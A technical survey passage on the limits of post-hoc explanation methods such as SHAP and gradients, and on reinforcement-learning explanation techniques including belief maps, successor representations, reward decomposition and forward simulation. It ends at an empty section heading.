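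SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input), did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input. Few people ask about a single pixel, so the results may apply less to explanations that highlight a whole object.

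Researchers do draw the conclusions that the theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

Unlike SHAP and integrated gradients, the gradient is guaranteed to give the right answer for small enough changes, though how small depends on the model. For the applicant with a debt of £5,000, the gradient is −3 points per £1,000, which correctly implies that repaying a little would help. It also implies that repaying everything would add 15 points, but her score would actually fall to 0.

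### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question and then testing it directly on the model. If an applicant wants to know how borrowing another £1,000 would affect their score, the bank doesn't need an attribution. It can enter a debt of £6,000 and read off the score, which is 6.

Questions about a range of values take more queries. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether raising the brightness of a pixel in an X-ray's watermark by up to 0.05 can change a diagnostic model's output by 0.01 or more. If the output never changes by more than the brightness does, a change of 0.01 at one brightness means there must also be some change at every brightness less than 0.01 away. Five queries spaced 0.01 apart are therefore enough to detect any such effect.

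Inferring a model's behaviour from queries relies on a known limit to how fast its output can change. Without that limit, the model could behave differently on inputs between any two that were tested. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels at once, with no false alarms and a 90% chance of finding a real effect, would take roughly 20,000 queries.

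An explanation that describes a model exactly may still mislead readers about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives small examples, one of which works like a kitchen scale. The scale shows the weight of a full jar, and a model estimates the contents by subtracting the weight of the empty jar. The empty jar's weight is unrelated to how much is inside, but the model needs it, so SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all attribute part of the output to it. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that heavier jars tend to hold less.

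If someone enters a higher jar weight and leaves the scale reading alone, the estimate falls. Swapping the actual jar for a heavier one also raises the reading, so the estimate stays the same. A user who asks what would happen "if this input changed" has to say which change she means. The explainer can answer for an actual swap only if it knows how the inputs are related outside the model, which it can't learn by querying the model alone.

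### When an explanation is informative

A user may have no particular question and just want to understand the model better. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether an explanation of one output reveals anything about the model's other outputs.

They begin with the functions that the model might be, given what the reader already knows. The output rules out every function that gives a different output for this input. An explanation is trivial if it rules out nothing more. "Your score was 10 because the model gave you 10" is perfectly faithful to the model but trivial. An explanation that the bank invents without looking at the model is also trivial.

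Ruling out a few odd functions is not much use either, so Günther and colleagues set a stricter standard based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. Pick n inputs at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

R = average of max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

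Here σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because labels set by coin tosses agree with its outputs as often as they disagree. An explanation is informative if the functions that fit both the output and the explanation have a lower complexity than those that fit the output alone.

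Günther and colleagues apply this test to four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP values, rules ("applicants with debts between £3,000 and £5,000 get the loan") and counterfactuals ("you would have got the loan with a debt of £4,000"). Several of their results concern decision trees. A decision tree reaches an output through a series of checks on the inputs, and its depth is the largest number of checks it can make.

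| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP values | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Rule with some exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Rule with no exceptions | | A tree of any depth |
| Some input with a different decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
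| The nearest input with a different decision | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for gradients is simple. Altering a smooth function in a tiny region around one point can give it a new slope there, and if the region is small enough, the n random inputs will almost certainly lie outside it. So the slope at that point doesn't limit what the function does at those inputs.

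SHAP uses the model's outputs over a much wider area, but it can still miss how the model treats other applicants. The version that Günther and colleagues study depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the bank records debts to the penny, other applicants will hardly ever share an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can then treat them in any way and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same, which leaves the explanation unchanged.

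If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, SHAP recovers exactly what each input contributed to the applicant's score. Günther and colleagues prove that even for these models, SHAP values are still uninformative if the functions can be trees of any depth.

A rule without exceptions is informative because it covers a whole region of inputs. The nearest input with a different decision is informative for the same reason, since any closer input must get the same decision as the input being explained. But the algorithms used in practice only search for some nearby input with a different decision and don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

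An explanation that is "uninformative" in the narrow sense used here may still tell an applicant something new. She can subtract the sum of her SHAP values from her score to find the model's average output. That average doesn't count as information in this sense, because a deep tree can have any average and still match any labels on n random inputs. Calling the gradient uninformative is also consistent with its guarantee for small changes, since the guarantee holds in a region that may be too small to contain any other applicant.

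### What restores information

One way to make explanations informative is to use a simpler model. For gradients to be informative, the function's slope must change slowly as well as stay within a limit, because even an almost straight line can have tiny wiggles that make its slope at any one point uninformative.

The alternative is to keep the model and add a guarantee to the explanation. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her gradient for debt is −3, and guarantees that within £1,000 of her present debt the slope changes by at most 2 per £1,000. The slope then stays between −5 and −1 in that range. If she repays £1,000, it averages between −4 and −2 along the way, so she can be sure of gaining between 2 and 4 points (the true figure is 2). Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a guarantee are informative for any smooth function with limited slopes. Someone still has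 to establish the guarantee, which could take a formal proof about the network.

The theorems' limits hold even when the explainer is honest and computes every average exactly, with no errors from limited data. They apply equally to a developer who uses SHAP to debug her own network and to an applicant who gets SHAP values from a bank. If an explanation is consistent with every possible behaviour of the model on other inputs, clearer wording or a better chart will not add the missing information.

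Günther and colleagues add that a set of explanations can't be informative if each one is uninformative alone. This isn't true in general, because two numbers can be useless separately but decisive together when only their sum matters. It does seem to hold for the gradient and SHAP results, since the same small alterations can avoid any finite number of explained inputs.

Their standard also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Gradients reveal a linear function completely, but as the limit on how fast slopes can change is relaxed, they end up revealing nothing about smooth functions in general. The definition doesn't show where they stop being useful. Günther and colleagues note that some accurate image classifiers have slopes that change slowly, so such a limit may be realistic for some networks. For models without such a guarantee, they find it hard to imagine that current local explanations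 could be suitable for audits or regulation.

### What would an ideal reader gain?

Doctors and loan officers may care more about the case in front of them than about the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves a decision. In their example, a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy has the patient's data, a model's prediction and an explanation of the prediction.

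An ideal reader knows how often each combination of data, prediction and explanation goes with the disease, and always draws the right conclusion. Guo and colleagues prove that the explanation does not help her. For a fixed model, the data and the prediction determine the explanation, so she could have worked it out in advance. If she thought the patient had a 70% chance of having the disease before she read it, she will still think so afterwards. By the same argument, the prediction does not help her if she has all the data the model used.

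No one with the same data can do better on average than this ideal reader. Guo and colleagues give a biopsy a value of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and give no biopsy a value of 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that an ideal reader would do about 0.12 better on average than a doctor who treated every patient alike, an improvement of roughly a quarter. No explanation of the model could help a doctor who has the same data by more than that.

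Real doctors have limited time and skill, so an explanation might help them even if it only tells them what they could in principle work out, just as most people are glad to be told the answer to 17 × 24. Guo and colleagues accept this, and conclude that anyone who expects an explanation to help is assuming that its readers fall short of the ideal. Experiments are then needed to find out whether it helps them. They cite a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. This is an average over many tasks, and explanations may help with some of them, but it is a poor result for methods whose main justification is that people need them.

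The proof also assumes that the reader in effect knows the model, because she knows which explanation goes with each input. The loan applicant knows her debt and her score but not the formula, so she can't work out that her gradient is −3. Although Guo and colleagues show that an ideal reader learns nothing new about the patient from explanations, an ordinary reader could still learn something new about the model.

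A reader who doesn't know the model also depends on whoever provides the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests, and that the bank can choose among many explanations of the same decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue, with a sketch of a proof, that any method that sees only inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some pair of models, one fair and one unfair. Seeing only inputs and outputs therefore isn't enough to certify how a model reached its decisions.

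### From one decision to many steps

All these theorems concern functions that give one output for one input. They apply to an agent when the question is about a single choice, such as whether a robot in a given state would still go east if one sensor reading were different. Han and colleagues' result covers the scores a policy gives to actions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does too, if the agent could have any policy from a rich enough class.

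One might hope that an agent's action values would escape, because the values of successive states have to fit together. They do have to, but this rules out nothing if the rewards are unknown. For any table of action values and any dynamics, the rewards

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

make that table exactly right. An explainer that does know the rewards and the dynamics, and that the values are accurate, can calculate every value itself and has no need of an attribution.

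The results of Günther and colleagues are harder to apply to agents because they assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution. An agent's choices affect which states it reaches, so two candidate policies would reach different states. The theorems apply to a fixed collection of recorded states, but they don't establish what an explanation reveals about the states an agent will reach later.

Correct explanations of each decision can also miss what matters about a run. The robot from the earlier examples might have a sensor that detects water on the ramp. At the start, it ignores the sensor and goes east. On the ramp, it continues if the surface is dry and turns back if it is wet. SHAP, LIME and the gradient all correctly give the sensor a score of zero for the decision at the start. For the decision on the ramp, an explainer can correctly report that the robot turned back because of the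 water. But neither explanation shows that on a wet day the robot will go back and forth between the start and the ramp until its battery runs out.

Forward simulation would reveal the loop at once, and it is the natural extension of querying the model directly. But each query is now a whole run, and chance may affect the result. An explainer may need nearly 400 runs for each change it tests to estimate the probability of an outcome to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The simulation also shows only what the agent does, not what it expects.

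Attributions don't recover what an agent expects either, because any method that uses only the finished agent would give identical attributions for the two learners with identical tables. The ideal-reader argument also applies to attributions, since an account computed from an agent's program and its observed run adds nothing for an ideal reader who has both. That reader can still learn something new from an account that draws on the training record, such as which of the two states a learner's 0.25 came from.

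## What does an account recorded during learning guarantee?

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* proposes that an agent keep a second table while it learns its action values. This table, the belief map, stores the future visits to states and actions that each value came from. Because the map must be in place before training starts, it is not a post-hoc explainer, and the impossibility results don't rule it out. Yau, Russell and Hadfield told their reviewers that the paper's second theorem guarantees this explainer is "always correct". The theorem guarantees less than that, although its proof can support a stronger claim.

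### One update for two tables

For each state s and action a, the belief map H(s, a) is a table with an entry for every state and action in the environment. Each entry is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state, counting from the present move. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action the agent is certain to take two moves from now has an entry of 0.81. If the chance is only 50%, the entry is 0.405.

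If a* is the action with the highest estimate in s′, the Q-learning update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

The belief map gets a matching update:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the action just taken and a 0 everywhere else. The second rule adds a visit instead of a reward, and a share of the next action's map instead of the same share of that action's value. If the run ends at s′, both shares are zero.

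The maps take up far more memory than the values. In Taxi, an agent needs 500 × 6 = 3,000 action values, but it also needs 3,000 maps with 3,000 entries each, which is nine million numbers. The first reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* noted that the method suits only problems without a huge number of states and actions.

### Why the two tables agree

A map is consistent if multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives the action value:

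Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] R(x, b)

The sum runs over every state x and action b. According to Theorem 2, this equation holds after every update if both tables start at zero.

The proof is by induction. Before training, both sides are zero. Suppose the equation holds for every state and action just before an update. The update replaces the old map with

(1 − α) H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*)]

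Now multiply this by the rewards and add up. The old map gives Q(s, a), the next action's map gives Q(s′, a*), and 1(s, a) picks out the single reward R(s, a). The total is

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a*)]

which is exactly the updated action value. The update changes no other value or map, so the equation still holds everywhere, and the same argument covers the next update.

One line of the published proof for Q-learning leaves out the discount factor γ, so the equation as printed fails whenever γ is below 1. This is only a slip, because the update rules include γ. The published proof for double Q-learning also includes it. That variant uses two tables of action values, one to choose the next action and the other to supply its value.

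### Consistent but not accurate

Suppose an agent always moves from s0 to s1 and then to the end of the run. It has one action in each state and gets a reward of 2 for leaving s1. The step size is 0.5, there is no discounting, both tables start at zero, and each run updates s0 before s1.

On the first run, s1 still has a value of 0 when the agent updates s0, so s0 keeps its value of 0. The value of s1 then rises to 1. On the second run, the value of s0 rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Its map changes at the same time:

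| Runs | Value of s0 | Visits to s0 in its map | Visits to s1 in its map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The map is consistent throughout. After two runs, for example, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. But the agent actually visits each state once on every run. Someone who read the map as a forecast would conclude that the agent expects to reach s1 on only one run in four, although it has reached s1 on every run so far. The map's visit counts are too low because both tables started at zero.

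*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates an agent's outcomes, the measurable consequences of its behaviour, from its predictions, which are estimates of those outcomes. A belief map explains a prediction. After two runs, the agent's prediction is 0.5 and the outcome is 2, so a map showing the true visits would explain the 0.5 incorrectly.

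### Is the explainer "always correct"?

Consistency is only one equation for each map. In the chain, it requires that

0 × (visits to s0) + 2 × (visits to s1) = 0.5

This equation fixes the visits to s1 at 0.25, but a map could contain any number of visits to s0, even a million, because those visits bring no reward. In Taxi, each map has 3,000 entries but still only has to satisfy one equation.

The two learners with identical tables have different maps for s. In the first learner's map, the entry for s1 is 0.25 and the entry for s2 is 0, while in the second learner's map these entries are reversed. The maps therefore show a difference that the action values don't. But if someone swapped the two maps, both would still pass the consistency check, because s1 and s2 have the same reward. The recorded map is the right one because each update took the visits from the same place as the value, and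 the check can't confirm that this happened.

The proof supports a stronger claim than the theorem. If the sequence of moves and the choices of a* stay fixed, the induction works for any rewards, so the same map gives the value that the agent would have learned from those rewards. Only one map can do this for every set of rewards, because a reward of 1 for one entry and 0 for all the others makes the value equal to that entry of the map. So if "expects" refers to the future outcomes that training used to compute a value, the recorded map is the only correct one, and Yau, Russell and Hadfield were right to call it correct.

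This doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished map from a developer. The auditor can check that the map is consistent, but a forged map or one recorded by faulty code could pass that check. To rule these out, the auditor would have to repeat the training from a log of the agent's moves.

### What the theorem assumes

The tables must start at zero, or at least start out consistent. Designers sometimes give every action a high starting value so that the agent will try them all. Suppose the values in the chain start at 4 and the maps at zero. After two runs, s0 has a value of 3.5 but its map accounts for only 0.5. The gap between them follows its own rule:

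gap(s, a) ← (1 − α) gap(s, a) + αγ gap(s′, a*)

The end of a run passes no gap back to earlier steps, so the gaps gradually disappear. For s0, the gap is 4 after one run, 3 after two, 2 after three and about 0.04 after ten. If the discount factor is below 1 and the agent keeps updating every action with a suitable step size, every gap approaches zero. An action the agent never tries keeps its whole gap and an empty map, because its value comes entirely from the designer. Recording the share of each value that comes from the starting value would make the account complete again.

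The reward must also depend only on the state and the action. On the ramp, going east earns 10 if the robot reaches the charger and 0 if it ends up in the ditch. If a robot with a step size of 0.5 reaches the charger on its first trip and the ditch on its second, its value for going east is 2.5 and the count for that move in its map is 0.75. The map would match the value only if the reward for going east were 3.33, which is neither of the real rewards nor their average.

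In their blackjack experiment, Yau, Russell and Hadfield solved this problem by adding separate end states for winning, losing, drawing and going bust, so that each had a fixed reward. A map for the ramp can do something similar by counting the states that the robot enters. Once training has settled, these are the maps for going east from the start:

| Robot | Ramp | Charger | Ditch | Action value |
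|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasoned | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 |
| Lucky | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Ditch-seeking | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 |

The maps show what each robot expects. But the seasoned and ditch-seeking robots have the same map, so the explainer still needs the rewards from training to tell their goals apart.

Finally, both tables must use the same moves, the same step size and the same choice of a*. An agent in training often tries random actions, but Q-learning updates its values as if the agent would take the best action next. If the map were instead updated using the actions the agent actually tried, it would describe the agent's exploration and no longer match the Q-values.

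A map that meets all these conditions can still fail to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the lucky robot goes back to the real ramp with a step size of 0.5 and slides into the ditch on its first trip. Its value for continuing east on the ramp falls from 10 to 5, below the 8.1 for turning back. But the robot updated its value for the starting square before it slid, so when it returns to the start, its map still has 0.9 for the charger. It heads east for the reason the map gives, expecting the charger, but then turns back on the ramp.

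### Blackjack, taxi and cartpole

Yau, Russell and Hadfield tested belief maps on three standard problems. In blackjack, they trained an agent for 500,000 episodes. Its maps show the totals it expects to hold after taking another card. The second reviewer was puzzled that the dealer's hand never changed in these maps. Yau, Russell and Hadfield replied that the dealer shows one card, which stays the same while the agent plays, and that the agent had learned this. Forward simulation would show the same thing, so this result doesn't establish that the maps add anything to it.

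A better test used an agent deliberately trained badly, on a small and biased replay buffer, which is a store of past experience that an agent trains on repeatedly. Its belief map showed that it expected to reach 20 every time it took a card on 15. If all cards are equally likely, the real chance is one in 13, and the agent goes bust more than half the time. Forward simulation showed the real range of results and gave no sign that the training had gone wrong.

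The trained agent made the same mistake as the lucky robot, and the map revealed it. But the researchers had created the mistake themselves, and both the second reviewer and the meta-reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* suggested experiments to show that such mismatches arise in the real world.

In Taxi, the maps show the route that the agent expects to drive. Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how the two plans differ. The second reviewer asked why one of these comparisons highlighted squares that were on both routes. The reason is discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a square has an entry of 0.81 if the taxi reaches it after two moves and about 0.66 if it takes four. The comparison therefore shows differences in timing as well as in place, and a user could easily mistake one for the other. (The main text of the paper gives a discount factor of 1 for the Q-learning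 taxi agent, which would remove this effect, but the supplement gives 0.9.)

One of the taxi examples has two equally good routes. In the standard version of Taxi, every move has a reward of −1, so two routes of the same length have the same value and the consistency check can't distinguish them. The map depends on how the updates broke the tie. If they always used the same route, the map shows only that route, and if they used each route some of the time, it shows a mixture of both. That mixture is a good forecast for an agent that will break ties at random, but a poor one for an agent whose final values differ slightly, because that agent will always take the same route.

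In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau, Russell and Hadfield trained a table-based agent and one with a deep neural network on this task, and the network's maps were fuzzier. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. The proof relies on each update changing only one value and one map. An update to a network's weights can change its outputs for many states at once, so the errors in the values don't have to match the errors in the maps.

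The second reviewer asked what to conclude from the fuzziness. Yau, Russell and Hadfield suspected either a poor mix of experience in the replay buffer or a low learning rate, since a table-based map was also fuzzy when they trained it very slowly. They presented this as another insight from their method. But without the guarantee, the fuzziness may come from errors in the map rather than from what the agent expects. The consistency check can't rule out such errors, because cartpole normally gives a reward of 1 for every step, so any map with the right total number of visits would pass, even if it put them all in the wrong states.

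### Do the maps show intent?

The third reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* asked for evidence that the maps "indeed demonstrate agent `intent'". Yau, Russell and Hadfield cited the badly trained blackjack agent, Theorem 2 and a numerical check of the theorem. The theorem and the check concern consistency, and a wrong map can also be consistent. The blackjack agent is better evidence, because the researchers knew what was in its replay buffer and could tell what the agent ought to expect.

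The same reviewer asked why it was useful to show future states rather than future actions. Yau, Russell and Hadfield answered that their method could easily show actions, but a user would learn less from them. Actions would show how often the taxi moves in each direction over a whole run, whereas states show its route.

The word "intent" is also a problem, because the agent chooses by comparing action values and never uses its map. The map describes where those values came from, but deleting it would not change how the agent acts.

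Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, design an agent whose predictions do guide its choices. People first choose features of the future that they care about, such as how much fuel a spacecraft will use. The agent learns to predict these features for each action, and a second function C turns the predictions into an action value:

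Q(s, a) = C(predicted features for s and a)

Changing a prediction can therefore change what the agent does. Suppose the agent predicts that firing an engine will use five units of fuel and give a 90% chance of landing safely, while drifting will use three units and give a 60% chance. If each unit of fuel counts for −1 and a safe landing for 10, the agent prefers to fire the engine by

10 × (0.9 − 0.6) − 1 × (5 − 3) = 1

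Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the weighted differences add up to the difference in action value, as they do here. When C isn't a simple weighted sum, the researchers use integrated gradients to find the weights. Like consistency, soundness doesn't require the predictions to be true. The explanation above would still be sound if the real chance of landing safely were 20%.

Lin and colleagues also prove that, for a table-based version of the agent, the predictions come as close as desired to the truth about the optimal policy if the features carry enough information and the agent updates its learning targets at long enough intervals. They have no such guarantee for neural networks. Their approach also requires building the agent this way from the start, whereas a belief map can accompany ordinary Q-learning without changing what the agent learns.

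### The successor representation

The mathematics of belief maps is older than their use as explanations. The second reviewer pointed out their similarity to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, and Yau, Russell and Hadfield agreed that the two were closely related. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the successor representation as the expected discounted number of future visits to each state under a given policy. An agent can learn it with updates of the same form as those for a belief map. Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the value of the policy:

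V(s) = Σ M(s, x) R(x)

Here M(s, x) is the expected number of visits to state x after starting in s. The settled maps for the three ramp robots are also successor representations, with the first action fixed as "east".

Researchers developed the successor representation to help agents adapt when rewards change. Suppose the seasoned robot now gets a reward of −10 for ending up in the ditch. It can use its map to calculate that going east from the start now has a value of 0.45 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 0, which is less than the 2 from the socket. The robot can then switch to the socket without another trip over the ramp. A user can also use the map to work out how a different reward would have changed the robot's choice.

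The answer is only approximate, because the map is accurate only if the robot keeps to its old policy. The robot could now go east, turn back on the ramp and then go to the socket, for a return of 1.62, but its map has no record of that plan. Carvalho and colleagues describe the recalculated values as typically "a good first guess". If someone dried the ramp, the map itself would be wrong until the robot relearned it.

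Successor features count features of states, such as how often a robot gets wet, instead of the states themselves. Lehnert and Littman (2019) state in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that learning these counts is equivalent to learning to predict the value of a single policy. Successor features work in environments with far too many states to list. But a user can find out only about the features that the agent counts, and the counts give the exact value only if the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

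A single map also leaves out which visits belong to the same run. Suppose a delivery robot's map has 0.5 visits to the kitchen and 0.5 to the lift, with no discounting. Half of its trips may go through both places and half through neither, or each trip may go through exactly one. Someone worried about food getting into the lift couldn't use the map to determine whether the robot visits both places on the same trip.

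Lehnert and Littman show that if the maps for every state and action are exact, an explainer can work backwards from them to the probability of each move. The method doesn't work on maps from the middle of training. After two runs of the chain, the same calculation gives the agent a probability of −1/3 of staying in s0. The map was an accurate record of how the agent's value arose, but it could not be a set of true visit counts for any environment.

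### Splitting the value by type of reward

Many users care less about which states an agent expects than about which rewards it is after. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into types and learn a separate action value for each. In a racing game, for example, this could show whether a car swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash. The separate values add up to the ordinary action value:

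Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each part has to be based on the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend finding the next action with the highest total value and using that action to update every part. They prove that when the values are stored in a table, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, each part approaches its correct value for the optimal policy.

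A belief map contains all of this information. If it starts at zero and follows the same updates, multiplying it by the rewards of one type gives that type's part of the value. The parts do not contain all the information in the map, because they omit outcomes without a reward. For the seasoned robot, the decomposition would attribute 4.5 to the charger and nothing to the ditch, although half of the robot's trips end there. It would still distinguish this robot from the ditch-seeking one, whose 4.5 would all come from the ditch. It would distinguish the two learners only if the rewards in s1 and s2 counted as different types.

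| Record | What it keeps | What it guarantees when stored in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Expected visits to each state and action | From a zero start, it matches the action value after every update |
| Successor representation | Expected visits to each state under one policy | If exact, it gives that policy's value for any rewards |
| Reward decomposition | The part of the value that comes from each type of reward | Each part approaches its true value for the optimal policy |

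An older method, HRA, breaks the rule about shared behaviour. It updates each part as if the agent will next take the best action for that type of reward alone, even though the agent chooses its actions by the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested both methods, using neural networks, in a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The grid was small enough for them to calculate the true parts for each agent's current policy. The parts from their own method ended up with almost no error, while HRA's had large errors.

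In one square, HRA's agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the run ended. Its value for treasure was based on collecting the treasure on a later move, and its value for gold was based on going to get the gold, but the agent never did either. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the run and any chance of gold, so walking into the wall had a higher total value.

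HRA's parts add up exactly to the values that the agent acts on, but they predict its future badly. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that such explanations can be misleading, yet they used these same parts to work out why the agent kept walking into the wall. The parts would have misled a user about how much gold the agent would collect, but they would have correctly explained why it ignored the treasure.

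The parts can also expose an error that doesn't show in the total. In a simulated moon landing, HRA's agent had large positive values for types of reward that could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Adam could produce small positive values early in training, which later updates amplified. Anyone who knows that a type of reward is always a penalty can spot such a mistake in the finished agent, without a record of its training.

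## Can an account of expected outcomes be added after training?

A belief map must be set up before training starts, so it can't help someone who has only a finished agent. Forward simulation needs only the finished agent and an environment to run it in, and the second reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* called it "a pretty easy thing to do". The third reviewer still urged Yau, Russell and Hadfield to compare the two approaches more clearly after they had replied. Later methods go beyond simulation and learn what follows from a finished agent's action at each future step. They can describe where the agent's policy leads, but whether they also describe what the agent learned to expect depends on the data they use.

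### Running the agent forward

The second reviewer pointed to earlier work by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their method needs the agent's policy and a model of the environment's dynamics, called a transition model. This model can be the environment's known rules, or a separate program can learn it from data. The explainer looks up the agent's action in the current state, draws a next state from the model, and repeats this for as many steps as the user wants.

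A list of raw states may mean little to a user, so van der Waa and colleagues translate it into concepts chosen in advance, such as "next to a trap". The user can also suggest other actions. The explainer then raises the values of those actions enough that the agent prefers them, and runs the simulation again. Someone who asked why the seasoned robot doesn't go west would learn that going west always leads to the socket, while going east leads to the charger on half of the trips and the ditch on the rest.

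Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest showing only the most probable path, which they find by taking the most likely transition at each step. This can leave out a lot. If the charger had a 60% chance, the path would end there and the user would not be told about the ditch. The method may also miss the most probable path. Suppose an action leads to X 60% of the time and to Y 40% of the time. X leads to three equally likely places, but Y leads to only one. The method picks a path through X, which has a 20% chance, although the path through Y has a 40% chance.

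### Which odds the simulation uses

A simulation can disagree with what an agent expects, as with the lucky robot. Yau, Russell and Hadfield list several reasons. The environment may be random, or may differ between training and use. The learning method may be biased, and a replay buffer may hold an unrepresentative mix of experience.

The belief map and a simulation can also differ when the agent has made no mistake. In cartpole, the physics is deterministic, so rerunning a simulation from the same position gives the same path. But the table-based agent sees only which of 162 bins the cart and pole are in, and many positions share a bin. Yau, Russell and Hadfield think this is why its belief map spreads over many future states while the simulation shows a single path. The map covers all the runs that start in the same bin, including the simulated one.

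An explainer can get closer to an agent's expectations by simulating the agent in a different transition model, one built only from the agent's training record. The lucky robot's record contains no trip that ended in the ditch, so the simulated robot always reaches the charger, as the real robot expects. The second reviewer had asked how much the errors in a model built from data would affect the explanation. Those errors are a defect when the explainer is forecasting behaviour, but to account for the agent's expectations, the model should contain the same errors as the agent's experience.

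Even this model may not weigh the experience as the agent did. Suppose a learner with a step size of 0.5 goes from s to s2 on three trips and then to s1 on the fourth. A model that counts trips gives s1 a 25% chance, but the latest trip has half the weight in the learner's action value.

Without the record, an explainer can still compare the action values with simulated returns. The lucky robot's value for going east from the start is 9, but its simulated returns average 4.5. Each return is either 0 or 9, so 100 trips are enough to make the gap obvious. The comparison shows that the value is too high, but not which outcome the robot misjudged. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, so a gap doesn't always come from a false expectation. A match doesn't prove that the expectations are right either, because the two learners had accurate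 values but opposite expectations after long training on their fixed records.

### The best and worst that could happen

Some users want to know how badly a run could go. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) describe an agent's future with three scenarios of k moves: the most probable, the one with the best final reward and the one with the worst. They prove that finding any of these is hard in general.

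Saulières and colleagues base their proof on the problem of deciding whether a map of n towns contains a group of k + 1 towns in which every pair has a direct road. Computer scientists believe that the running time of any method for solving this problem includes a power of n that grows with k. The proof turns the problem into an environment that moves at random along the roads while the agent does nothing. The final reward is the number of roads that the visited towns lack to form such a group. A run can end with a reward of 0 only if the starting town belongs to such a group, so a fast way to find the worst case would also solve the problem quickly.

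The difficulty comes from the number of states. Each state in this environment includes a list of the towns visited so far, and 50 towns allow over 10¹⁵ lists. In an environment with few enough states to go through one by one, an explainer can find all three scenarios exactly by working backwards from the last move.

For larger environments, Saulières and colleagues train a second agent to act as the environment. A hostile version learns to choose the results that hurt the first agent most, and a favourable version those that help it most. They tested this in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes and each move has three equally likely results. They scored each hostile scenario by the share of 10,000 random runs in which the agent did at least as well, and each favourable scenario by the share in which it did no better.

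On a four-by-four map, both kinds of scenario got a perfect score from all seven starting squares tested. On an eight-by-eight map, the averages were 0.83 for hostile scenarios and 0.82 for favourable ones, and the low scores came from squares the agent rarely visited. Five moves on the ice can play out in at most 3⁵ = 243 ways, so the 10,000 random runs would cover practically all of them, and the explainer could have checked each one instead. In a larger test, with four drones in a wind, the averages were 0.94 and 0.92. A perfect score would prove less there, because 10,000 runs have only a 1% chance of including a disaster that happens once in a million runs.

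If a hostile environment makes the agent fall into a hole, a fall is possible. If it doesn't, the agent may be safe, or the hostile environment may have learned badly. On a map where a careful agent could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing, and Saulières and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the agent's policy was good. They could have proved that it was by tracing every possible slip across the map's 49 squares.

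### A forecast for every future step

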